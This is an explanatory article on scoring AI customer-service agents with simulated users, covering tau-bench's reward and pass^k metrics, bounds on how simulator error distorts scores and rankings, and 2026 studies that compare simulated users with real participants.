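# How to score AI agents with simulated users so that the numbers reflect real people

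## How an agent gets a score from a simulated user

An AI agent is a system, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone, often by chatting with that person and operating other software. For example, an airline's customer-service agent reads a passenger's messages, looks up the booking and can cancel it. Before releasing an agent, its developers want to know how often it completes its task and whether it does better than an earlier version. They often find out by having a second language model, called a simulated user or user simulator, play the customer. The two programs hold a conversation, and a check at the end decides whether it succeeded. The agent's score is the share of successes over many conversations.

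The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The Greek letter tau stands for tool-agent-user. Researchers at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. This section follows one of its conversations closely because many later benchmarks extend τ-bench or borrow its scoring.

### One conversation

τ-bench has two settings, a web shop and an airline. Behind the airline stands an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, meaning functions it can call to work with that database: six of them change records and seven do not. It also has a policy document with the airline's rules.

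The simulated user gets a short instruction that the agent never sees. In Yao and colleagues' example, the user is Mia Li, who wants her latest reservation to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The instruction also includes a fallback in case the airline cannot change the booking, and a direction to be concise. The simulated user sees this instruction and the messages it exchanges with the agent but, like a real customer, does not see the agent's tool calls.

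The simulated user starts by asking for a different flight. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 18:00 the day before. The policy prohibits changes to such tickets and allows passengers to cancel them only within 24 hours of booking. The agent's prompt gives the current time as 15:00, which is 21 hours after booking. The agent explains that it can't change the flight but can cancel it and book a new one, and asks whether to do so. The simulated user tells it to just cancel, then. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the record in the database to "cancelled".

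A reaction is whatever the user does after an agent's turn, such as answering, objecting, accepting, asking something or leaving. Mia Li's last reaction affected the outcome, because if the simulated user had accepted the whole offer, the agent would have booked another flight and the database would have ended up in a different state.

Yao and colleagues used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as the user. The program adds each agent message to the chat history, then samples the next user message from the model. Because the sampling is random, the same history can lead to different replies, whereas the database always responds the same way to a given tool call. The episode ends when the simulated user writes a fixed stop marker to signal that the matter is closed.

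### From the final database to a reward

Each task has an answer key that lists the changes the agent should have made to the database and any facts it should have told the user. In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. According to her instruction, she will take whichever option saves her more money but wants to hear both amounts. The key therefore contains one database change, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear somewhere in the agent's messages.

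The reward is the number that the finished conversation receives. In τ-bench it is a product of two parts:

r = r_action × r_output

The first part is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the key produces, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required strings. The agent can conduct the conversation in any way and look up any information, but it gets no partial credit. The check also has faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard page, warns of errors in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

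A check like this needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated user might name different cards in different runs, and the final databases would differ through no fault of the agent. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, tightened the wording and repeated the process. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. The finished instruction specifies how the user will react in the situations its writers foresaw, and the language model improvises in all others.

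### From rewards to a score

An agent's score is its average reward over many tasks, usually with several conversations per task. In the original experiments, gpt-4o scored about 61% on the 115 shop tasks and about 35% on the 50 airline tasks. One agent's score is a level, and the difference between two agents' scores is a comparison. The distinction matters because an error that raises both agents' scores by the same amount makes both levels wrong but doesn't change the comparison.

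An average hides how steady an agent is. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run each task n times and count the successes, c. Then work out what fraction of the possible selections of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

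Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two tasks and four runs of each:

- Task A, 4 successes: pass^1 = 4/4 = 1, and pass^2 = 6/6 = 1.
- Task B, 2 successes: pass^1 = 2/4 = 0.5, and pass^2 = 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

This agent has a pass^1 of 0.75, which is its average reward, and a pass^2 of about 0.58. An agent that succeeded in three of four attempts on every task would have the same average but a pass^2 of only 0.5. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for this agent pass@2 is about 0.92. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep the one that works, but a customer who wants a refund usually gets one attempt. Some papers report both measures, including *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which is about training agents.

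For gpt-4o in the shop, pass^8 was about 25%. If the model had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2% of the time, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

Every run of a τ-bench task starts with the same instruction and database, so runs initially differ only in the wording that the two language models sample. The pass^k score therefore measures how consistently the agent succeeds across the variation that this particular simulated user produces. If the simulated user phrases its request in much the same way every time, a high pass^k is weak evidence of how the agent would handle customers who ramble or change their minds.

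### Playing the user and judging the result

A language model can do two easily confused jobs in such a test. It can write the user's turns, and it can judge how the conversation went. In τ-bench the simulated user only writes the turns and decides when to stop, since ordinary code compares the databases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also separates the simulator, the agent and the automatic reward, but adds a questionnaire after the conversation. Human or simulated users rate the agent's work in it, so a simulated user who fills it in does both jobs.

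Many conversations, such as a tutor's explanation or a piece of travel advice, don't change a database, so there is no final state to compare and a person or a model has to judge them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes rewards becoming more complex as simulated users become vaguer and more emotional, from a single success signal to separate models trained to give the reward.

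The simulated user and the judge can fail independently, so fixing the judge does not fix the simulated user. An overly patient simulated user lets a clumsy agent reach a good ending that it would not have reached with a person. A lenient judge passes a bad ending.

### Why a program plays the user

A recorded conversation is a poor substitute for a simulated user because it can't respond to what the agent says. Suppose that in the recording the agent asked for a reservation number and the customer typed one. If the new agent asks for a surname instead, the customer's next line won't answer the question, and the rest of the recording is useless. Test conversations written by hand have the same problem. *Announcing User Simulation in ADK Evaluation* (Melnyk and Sangameswaran, 2025) describes scripted pairs of user input and expected output that break at the slightest change in the agent's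 behaviour. It introduces a feature of Google's toolkit for building agents that takes a fixed opening message and a plan in plain language, then uses a language model to write the rest of the user's messages as the conversation unfolds.

The main drawback of having real people respond to the agent is the expense. τ-bench has 165 tasks, so running each one eight times takes 1,320 conversations for a single agent. A team that changes its agent every week would have to pay for that many conversations every week. Training can require far more, because in reinforcement learning the agent practises in many conversations and its model is adjusted based on the rewards.

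Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. A developer can test two agents a year apart with the same instruction and the same starting database, which is hard to arrange with human volunteers. The test repeats only approximately, because the simulated user's words differ from run to run. Replacing the model behind the simulated user with a newer one also changes the test, even if the tasks stay the same.

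### From hand-written rules to prompted language models

Simulated users are older than today's language models. In the 1990s, researchers building telephone systems that booked travel by voice needed more practice dialogues than they could record. Some wrote rules for an artificial caller, while others used recorded calls to estimate probabilities, such as how often callers who are asked for their destination actually name one. These simulators mostly exchanged abstract codes ("inform: destination = Boston") rather than sentences. Jost Schatzmann and colleagues surveyed the statistical kind in 2006. A year later they published a simulator built around an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say, which the program updates after each system turn. *ARGUS*, a simulator from October 2026, still uses an agenda.

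With language models, developers no longer had to spell out a user's behaviour in symbols. By 2023, researchers had used the models to play characters in text adventures and inhabitants of small artificial societies. Yao and colleagues used this role-playing ability to measure how reliable an agent is, replacing the rules with a paragraph of plain English. Their simulated user is a role-playing simulator, a general language model prompted to act as a user. The other main type today is the trained simulator, for which developers adjust a model's weights on messages that real users wrote.

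### Simulated users in 2026

τ-bench itself has grown into a family. In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the user of a telephone company has tools too, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same design, explains what this adds: the agent must talk the user through operating them, as a support line does. τ³-bench followed in March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it brings repairs to the older tasks, a bank whose rules lie scattered over 698 documents, and spoken calls. Success in the bank still depends on the final database.

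The newest member, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), asks one AI system to build a customer-service agent, which simulated users then test. The builder gets a company's records and, in some tasks, a simulated client who knows requirements that the records lack. In those tasks, language models play both the client, whom the builder can question, and the customers who later test the agent. The best builder's agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent that experts wrote.

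Scores on these tests change quickly. Barres (2026), one of the developers of the τ-bench family, reports that the best score in the banking setting rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May 2026. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%. In the older airline setting, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 79.5% for GPT-5.5. That score is not directly comparable with gpt-4o's 35% because it comes from a subset that excludes the tasks known to be faulty.

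Tests outside the family include UserBench, ToolSandbox and VitaBench. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares itself with eleven other interactive benchmarks and lists only two of them, τ-Trait and VitaBench, as having users who show emotions or behavioural traits.

Developers also train agents on simulated users. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train agents that talk with users and call tools, then tests them on τ-bench and τ²-bench. UserRL offers practice environments for persuasion, travel planning and clarifying vague requests, all with language models playing the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulated user itself, to serve as an environment for training agents. *UserProxyBench* (2026) evaluates simulators for both benchmarks and training.

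### The reaction is a guess

Sierra's voice tests show how much an agent's score depends on the user's side of the call. With clear sound and a caller who never interrupts, voice agents from three providers completed 31 to 51% of tasks. With background noise, a poor line and a caller who cuts in, they completed 26 to 38%. The developers set how patient the caller is and how readily the caller interrupts, but running more simulated calls can't show them which settings resemble an airline's actual callers. Nor can more simulated conversations show whether the written replies in τ-bench are realistic. When the simulated Mia Li tells the agent to just cancel, a language model is guessing how a passenger would respond to a message that no passenger has ever read. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes chance variation but leaves any systematic error in the guesses, so the score measures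 how the agent serves people only to the extent that the guesses are good. A simulated user's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches that of real users in some stated respect, and the sim-to-real gap is the difference between what researchers measure with simulated users and with real ones. Some researchers have begun to measure that gap by putting people in the simulator's place, as in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and *Lost in Simulation* (2026). A simulator is calibrated for success if agents succeed with it as often as they do with real users, and calibrated for reactions if its reactions occur as often as theirs, and it can have either property without the other.

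## How errors in the simulated user become errors in the score

A wrong guess by the simulated user affects the score by changing what happens next, just as Mia Li's reply decided whether the agent booked another flight. Basic probability shows how large the resulting error can get and when it changes which of two agents looks better.

### One agent, two scores

To the agent, the user is part of the environment, much like the database, because the agent sends a message and gets something back. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the environment's transition function, which in reinforcement learning is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next state.

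Let h stand for everything that has happened in a conversation, up to and including the agent's latest message. Real users don't all react to the same h in the same way, so the rule is a probability distribution. Let P(u | h) be the probability that a real user reacts with u, and Q(u | h) the probability that the simulated user does. Then:

real score = expected reward when every reaction comes from P

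simulated score = expected reward when every reaction comes from Q

The expected reward is the value that the agent's average reward would approach as the number of conversations grows. The agent, tasks, database and reward rule are the same in both lines, so any gap between the scores comes from differences between P and Q. A team can sample from Q as often as its computing budget allows, but it can learn about P only from real people.

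### The largest gap that small errors allow

Suppose 70% of real users accept a certain offer and 30% object, while the simulated user accepts it 75% of the time and objects 25% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all reactions, which here is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05. Their overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each reaction, 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95, which equals one minus the distance.

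Now assume that this distance is at most ε at every user turn, whatever has happened before, and that a conversation has T user turns. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap from step to step. Applied to a conversation, their argument runs as follows:

1. Pair each real conversation with a simulated one. Before the user's first turn, the two are identical.
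2. At that turn, the distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can draw the two reactions in such a way that they match at least that often.
3. Where they match, the agent sees the same history and behaves the same way. The next user turn therefore keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the pairs that were still identical.
4. After T turns, at least (1 − ε)^T of the pairs are identical and earn identical rewards. In all the others, the rewards differ by at most 1.

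This gives the bound:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.05 and T = 8, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 0.34. A simulated user that is 5 points off at each turn could therefore shift the score by up to 34 points. An agent that succeeds with 60% of real users might score anywhere from 26% to 94%.

The older form of this result, known as the simulation lemma, adds a fresh error at every step. For a single reward at the end, that would give T × ε, which is 40 points here and an impossible 150 points for a conversation of 30 turns. Lobel and Parr point out that such a sum keeps counting errors in probability that has already gone astray. Their method gives 79 points for 30 turns. (Their own ε is the sum before halving, so it is twice the one used here.)

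They also prove by example that no one can improve the bound without further assumptions. In a version of the example adapted to simulated users, an agent succeeds with every real user because they all stay to the end, but the simulated user leaves for good with probability 0.05 at each of eight turns. The real score is 100% and the simulated score is 66%.

In practice, ε is hard to measure. Two people rarely type exactly the same message, so the distance between distributions over exact wordings is close to 1 and the bound allows any score. Getting a useful figure requires grouping messages into kinds of reaction, such as accepting or objecting, and assuming that the wording within a kind doesn't affect the agent. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes total variation error as hard to estimate or minimise directly.

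### Why real gaps are usually smaller

To reach the bound, every error has to push the score in the same direction and turn a certain success into a certain failure. Few conversations are like that. A textbook, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), gives a second version of the simulation lemma that splits the gap into one contribution per step. For conversations, imagine that real users take the first turn and the simulator takes over, then that real users take the first two turns, and so on. Each time, one more turn passes from the simulator to real users, and the score changes by:

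average over h of Σ_u [P(u | h) − Q(u | h)] × V(h, u)

Here V(h, u) is the agent's chance of success if the user reacts with u and the simulator generates the rest of the user's turns. The T changes sum exactly to the real score minus the simulated score.

Real users accept the offer 70% of the time, and simulated users accept it 75% of the time. If the agent succeeds in 80% of conversations after an acceptance and 60% after an objection, the error at this turn raises the simulated score by 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.01, or one point. Eight such turns would add eight points, not 34. The gap would be smaller if some conversations never reached some of those turns, or if the simulated user was too agreeable at some turns and too stubborn at others.

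*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the user on τ-bench, and found that simulated users inflate agents' success rates. In some tests, the choice of simulator hardly affects the score. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and can ask the user for help, tried several language models as the user. The scores of an agent running on GPT-5.5 varied with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points on one success measure and 1.4 on another. People might still have produced a different score, since the models may share an error.

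### The most likely reaction is not enough

A simulator that always gives the most likely reaction can hide or exaggerate differences in how well agents perform. Suppose real users accept agent A's proposal with probability 0.55 and agent B's with probability 0.95, and an agent succeeds if the user accepts. The real scores are 0.55 and 0.95, but the simulator accepts both proposals every time, so both agents score 1. If agent A's proposal became slightly worse and real acceptance fell to 0.45, its simulated score would drop from 1 to 0.

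However, no simulator can predict individual reactions better than this one, which is right 55% of the time about the first proposal and 95% of the time about the second. A simulator that accepts at random with the correct probabilities gives both agents the correct score, but it matches a randomly chosen user's reaction only 50.5% and 90.5% of the time. A test of how often a simulator predicts the next reaction would therefore rank the simulator that gives wrong scores higher.

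A simulated user that always accepts when 55% of people accept has a single-turn error of 0.45 in the bound's terms. With errors of that size at eight turns, the bound allows a gap of 99 points. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the error in a single step, rather than its accumulation, is the likely problem with learned models of environments in general, which have a reputation for compounding errors.

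Language models told to play a user tend to have this fault. According to Suh and colleagues, they react nearly deterministically, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) measured the gap in a related task, in which simulated readers of science news answer questions. People answered 35.2% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know for 24.1%. A language model answering directly was right 91.6% of the time and never said it didn't know. Giving it a mixture of personas to play barely helped (90.2%). Its accuracy fell to 38.2% after the researchers also limited its memory, added a "don't know" option and sampled from a range of answers that the model wrote out.

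*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) also found that simulated users given different personas behaved much alike. This is why *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) clusters behaviours and compares how real and simulated users are spread across the clusters, rather than comparing individual replies.

### A wrong mix of users can reverse a ranking

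Even a simulator that plays every type of user perfectly can mislead if it plays them in the wrong proportions. Suppose agent A succeeds with 90% of patient users and 30% of impatient ones, perhaps because it asks many careful questions. Agent B is brisker and succeeds with 75% and 60%. If q is the share of impatient users, the scores are:

A: 0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.90 − 0.60q

B: 0.75 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q = 0.75 − 0.15q

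| Share of impatient users | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 74% | A |
| One third | 70% | 70% | Tie |
| 50% | 60% | 67.5% | B |

A developer whose simulated users are nearly all patient would release agent A. If half the actual customers are impatient, that is the wrong choice, even though each simulated conversation was realistic.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal among agents that operate a web browser. They took 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model, playing one of 44 personas, restate each task in that persona's words and answer the agent's questions. With the benchmarks' original instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash met 73.4% of the requirements on average and Grok 4.6 met 68.4%. With the personas, Grok led by 6 to 12 points in all four groups (experts, older adults, young adults and busy practical users).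 With the groups weighted equally, the two models would tie if about 40% of requests came from the personas and the rest used the original instructions.

Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so Gemini's 5-point lead on the original instructions could be due to chance. Grok's lead is based on four times as many runs. The personas are also simulated, and Li and colleagues warn against applying the differences between groups to real populations. Their result is evidence that the choice of simulated user can determine how models rank, but it doesn't show which ranking holds for real people.

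### More simulated runs reduce only chance variation

Suppose a team runs agent A through 10,000 independent conversations in which 5% of the simulated users are impatient. The score is about 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of less than one point either way. If half the real customers are impatient, the real score is 60%. The confidence interval measures only the uncertainty in the simulated score.

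Three kinds of uncertainty are at work here:

- **Chance variation between runs.** The same agent and simulated user produce different conversations each time. Four times as many runs halve this uncertainty.
- **Ignorance of the right user model.** The team doesn't know how an impatient customer would react to a given message, so the 30% and 60% success rates with such customers may be wrong.
- **Ignorance of the user population.** The team doesn't know what share of its customers is impatient.

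Engineers who simulate factories and queues faced this problem long before language models. Their simulations rely on estimates, such as how often customers arrive, and they call the resulting uncertainty in the output "input uncertainty". *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) equates it with what others call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as opposed to aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Introductory Tutorial*, by He and Song, notes that input uncertainty remains even after an infinite amount of simulation. One of its examples is a General Motors program that simulates car buyers to decide which features to offer. The buyers' preferences, which the company estimates from a survey, were the largest source of uncertainty in the predicted market performance.

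Learning about the population takes different data from learning about the user model. A survey or a sample of service calls can show how many customers are impatient, but the team has to observe customers using the agent to learn how they react to it. If the model has the wrong form, more data may not help. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the bias then persists even with a large data set. For example, a simulator might make each customer either patient or impatient throughout, while real customers start out patient and lose their patience at the third question. Estimating the share of each type more precisely would not correct that error.

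### When an error cancels in a comparison

An error that raises both agents' scores equally leaves the comparison between them intact, but not every error is of that kind. Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, analyse this with a model that, in simplified form, splits each simulated score into four parts:

simulated score = real score + common error + agent's own error + chance

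Subtracting agent B's score from agent A's removes the common error:

simulated difference = real difference + (A's own error − B's own error) + chance

Suppose two agents are tested on 100 tasks, and in 10 of them the simulated user volunteers a booking number that real customers can't find. Both agents pass these 10 tasks in simulation and fail them with real customers. Both scores are 10 points too high, but the difference between them is correct.

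The error in the share of impatient users doesn't cancel in this way, because it affects each agent in proportion to how much worse the agent does with those users. It would cancel only if both agents lost the same amount with them, but A loses 60 points and B loses 15. When 5% of simulated users are impatient instead of 50%, A's score is 27 points too high and B's is about 7 points too high. The difference of about 20 points turns A's real deficit of 7.5 points into an apparent lead of nearly 13.

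Song and colleagues show that if a simulated user causes different errors in two agents' scores, more runs can't average out the difference between those errors. The simulation can't measure that difference directly, because the scores combine it with the real difference between the agents. So even unlimited simulation can't reliably detect differences between agents below a certain size. Estimating each agent's error requires conversations with real people.

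*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that difficult users affect some agents more than others. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 45.5% of conversations with cooperative simulated users and 45.1% with impatient ones. Qwen3-235b's success rate fell from 41.4% to 37.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from about 4 points to 7.5. The researchers think apologies explain part of the difference. All the models apologised far more to angry users, and those that apologised most used up more of the 30 steps allowed for the task. Testing only with cooperative simulated users would not reveal this weakness.

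Comparisons are safest between agents that respond to users in similar ways. He and Song show that the error in a comparison depends on how differently the two options respond to a change in the inputs, and that it is zero, to a first approximation, if they respond identically. Two versions of an agent that differ only in how they search a database are good candidates for comparison. But if the new version asks fewer questions or pushes harder for a decision, an error in the simulated user's patience may affect the two scores quite differently.

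Comparing two agents doubles the worst-case error. One agent's score can be too high by the full bound and the other's too low by as much, so a bound of 34 points per score becomes 67 points for the difference. Lobel and Parr derive the same doubling for choosing the option that performs best in an imperfect model. That option's real performance can fall short of the best available by up to twice the bound.

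### Resembling users and predicting scores

Calibration for reactions and calibration for success serve different purposes. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator should resemble real users if it trains an agent, and predict the agent's score with real users if it evaluates one. For resemblance, they want the simulated user's policy, meaning its rule for choosing the next action, to be as similar as possible to that of real users. For prediction, they require:

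|real score − simulated score| ≤ tolerance

The evaluator chooses the tolerance to suit the purpose. An earlier definition required only that the simulator put two agents in the right order. Bernard and Balog show why this is too weak with an example in which two agents have real scores of 0.1 and 0.2. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both get the order right, but the second is far more useful. It also overestimates both agents by the same 0.05, so the difference between their scores is exactly right.

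They then tested whether the simulator that most resembles users also best predicts an agent's success rate. From five collections of conversations, on subjects such as bus timetables and shopping, they calculated how often users follow each type of agent action with a query or with feedback. Each collection in turn supplied the "real" users, who were compared with simulators based on the other four. For one agent, a simulator that resembled the users more closely on both of the study's measures got the success rate wrong by 80 points, while a less similar one was off by 20. In six of ten comparisons, the ranking of simulators by resemblance correlated negatively with their ranking by predictive accuracy.

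The experiment is small, and its design causes part of the disagreement. Most of the collections didn't record whether the user had succeeded, so Bernard and Balog assigned success with their own formula, which depends partly on the user's patience and attitude. Their measures of resemblance use only the sequence of actions, so they can't detect those traits.

The mathematics gives a firmer reason to expect such cases. If a simulator matched real users in every situation, ε would be 0 and every agent's score would be exactly right. An imperfect simulator can still predict scores well if its errors don't affect the outcome, such as errors in how it greets the agent. But a simulator that matches users almost everywhere can predict badly if it differs from them when they decide whether to accept a refund. A simulator can also predict badly even if each reaction has the right overall frequency.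 If real users accept all the good offers and none of the bad ones, a simulator that accepts half of each may have the right acceptance rate, but an agent won't score higher with it by making better offers.

A simulator can also predict one agent's score correctly by luck. Suppose it accepts proposals too readily but leaves too early. These errors may cancel out for one agent, but an agent that needs more turns to reach a proposal would lose more from the early exits and score too low. A correct prediction for one agent is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct. Before relying on the simulator, a team has to check its predictions against scores from real users, using several agents that behave differently.

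## What changed when real people replaced the simulated user

In 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated users in τ-bench with real people and kept the agent, the tasks and the reward rule the same. One group reported that simulated users make an agent look better than it does with real people, while the other reported that they make it look worse on the hardest tasks.

### 451 people, 165 tasks

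In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 tasks of the original benchmark. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations. A participant read the customer's instruction, typed messages to the agent, ended the conversation with a stop command and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also ran the agent on the same tasks three times with each of 31 language models as the user.

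The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its 495 conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8%. If the conversations with people are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the human figure is about 4 points either way. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a 14-point gap, although luck usually inflates the highest of 31 rates somewhat.

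The human rate also depends on which conversations the researchers kept. They had GPT-5 grade how well each participant played the role and answered the questionnaire, and they discarded the conversations that failed. GPT-5 rejected 15 of the 51 conversations in a trial, but one of the researchers would have accepted 6 of those 15. The grading penalised participants who made little effort or invented facts such as a user ID. Real customers also misremember things and give up, so the agent might have done worse with an unfiltered group.

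### How the conversations differed

Zhou and colleagues compared the users' messages using word lists and pattern matching. The table shows some of the larger differences. GPT-4o is a role-playing simulator here, UserLM-8b was trained on real users' messages, and CoSER-8B was trained to play characters.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
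| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and only later said they didn't know which order it was. That conversation took eight user turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The participant replied "No" and then "Wrong reservation",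 twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested starting with another booking.

The last row of the table is the researchers' main evidence on how users respond to an agent's errors. This evidence is indirect, because they counted the messages in that row wherever they appeared in a conversation and didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents because they reveal information early, tolerate errors and rarely get annoyed. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one behaviour. *UserProxyBench* provides some evidence against the idea that revealing information early helps the agent succeed. It tested a GPT-5.5 agent with several simulated users and recorded the simulators' faults. Revealing information too early was the most common fault, but the agent's success rate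 was on average 4 points lower in conversations where it occurred. Straying from the user's goal was much rarer and was associated with a 52-point drop. Early disclosure may shorten a conversation without making the agent more likely to succeed.

### Why the specialised simulators gave lower scores

Four of the 31 models had extra training to simulate users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following a complicated role, rather than because they were realistically difficult users. They also note that these models' messages did not resemble people's particularly well.

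*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), a later analysis, supports them. It reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and ran the same agent with several simulators. With UserLM-8b, one of the four specialised models, the agent succeeded only 22% of the time. The analysis then used a language model, with human review, to label each failure as the fault of the agent, the user or the test environment. UserLM-8b caused 75% of the failures in its conversations. The published differences imply that people caused about 21% of the failures in theirs.

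The agent's success rate was 70% with UserLM-8b and 75% with people, excluding failures caused by the user or the environment. The agent apparently did almost as well with UserLM-8b as with people when the simulator kept to its task. The comparison is rough because excluding different failures leaves a different mix of tasks in each group.

### Eighteen tasks, four countries

Seshadri and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, tested fewer tasks with a wider range of people. They first ran the shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by success rate, from 0% to 100%, and picked three tasks at each level. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that neither people nor the simulated user would act out a character.

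GPT-4o remained the agent when real people replaced the simulated user. The participants formed nine groups. Six were in the United States (three age bands from each of two populations), and the other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except for one with 22, and each person did four tasks.

To compare the two sets of results, the researchers adapted a measure called expected calibration error. It originally showed whether a classifier's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Their version is:

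calibration error = Σ_i w_i × |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at level i, s_i is its success rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The measure is zero if the rates agree at every level. Because it uses absolute differences, an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

For participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Two levels of simulated success rate account for more than half of that error. On tasks where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, a gap of 31 points. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of people, a gap of 21 points. If each level had an equal share of the conversations, the gaps at the other four levels would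 average about 10 points.

The researchers recruited White participants who described their everyday English as Standard American, and Black participants who described theirs as African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The results differed considerably:

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English (points) | Calibration error, AAVE (points) |
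|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group. The gap between the dialects was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but that figure depends on a group of only 22 participants. Recruitment in the United States also tied dialect to race, so the study can't separate the effect of how people wrote from other differences between the groups. The agent succeeded with 46.2% of young adults in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, but these differences were not statistically significant. The calibration errors for the three countries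 were 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points, respectively.

The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers. This difference may help explain what went wrong. The comparison used one simulated user for every group, so the simulated success rate was the same for all of them and could not have matched two groups whose results were 11 points apart.

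Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with real people and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated users, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much effort on improving the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

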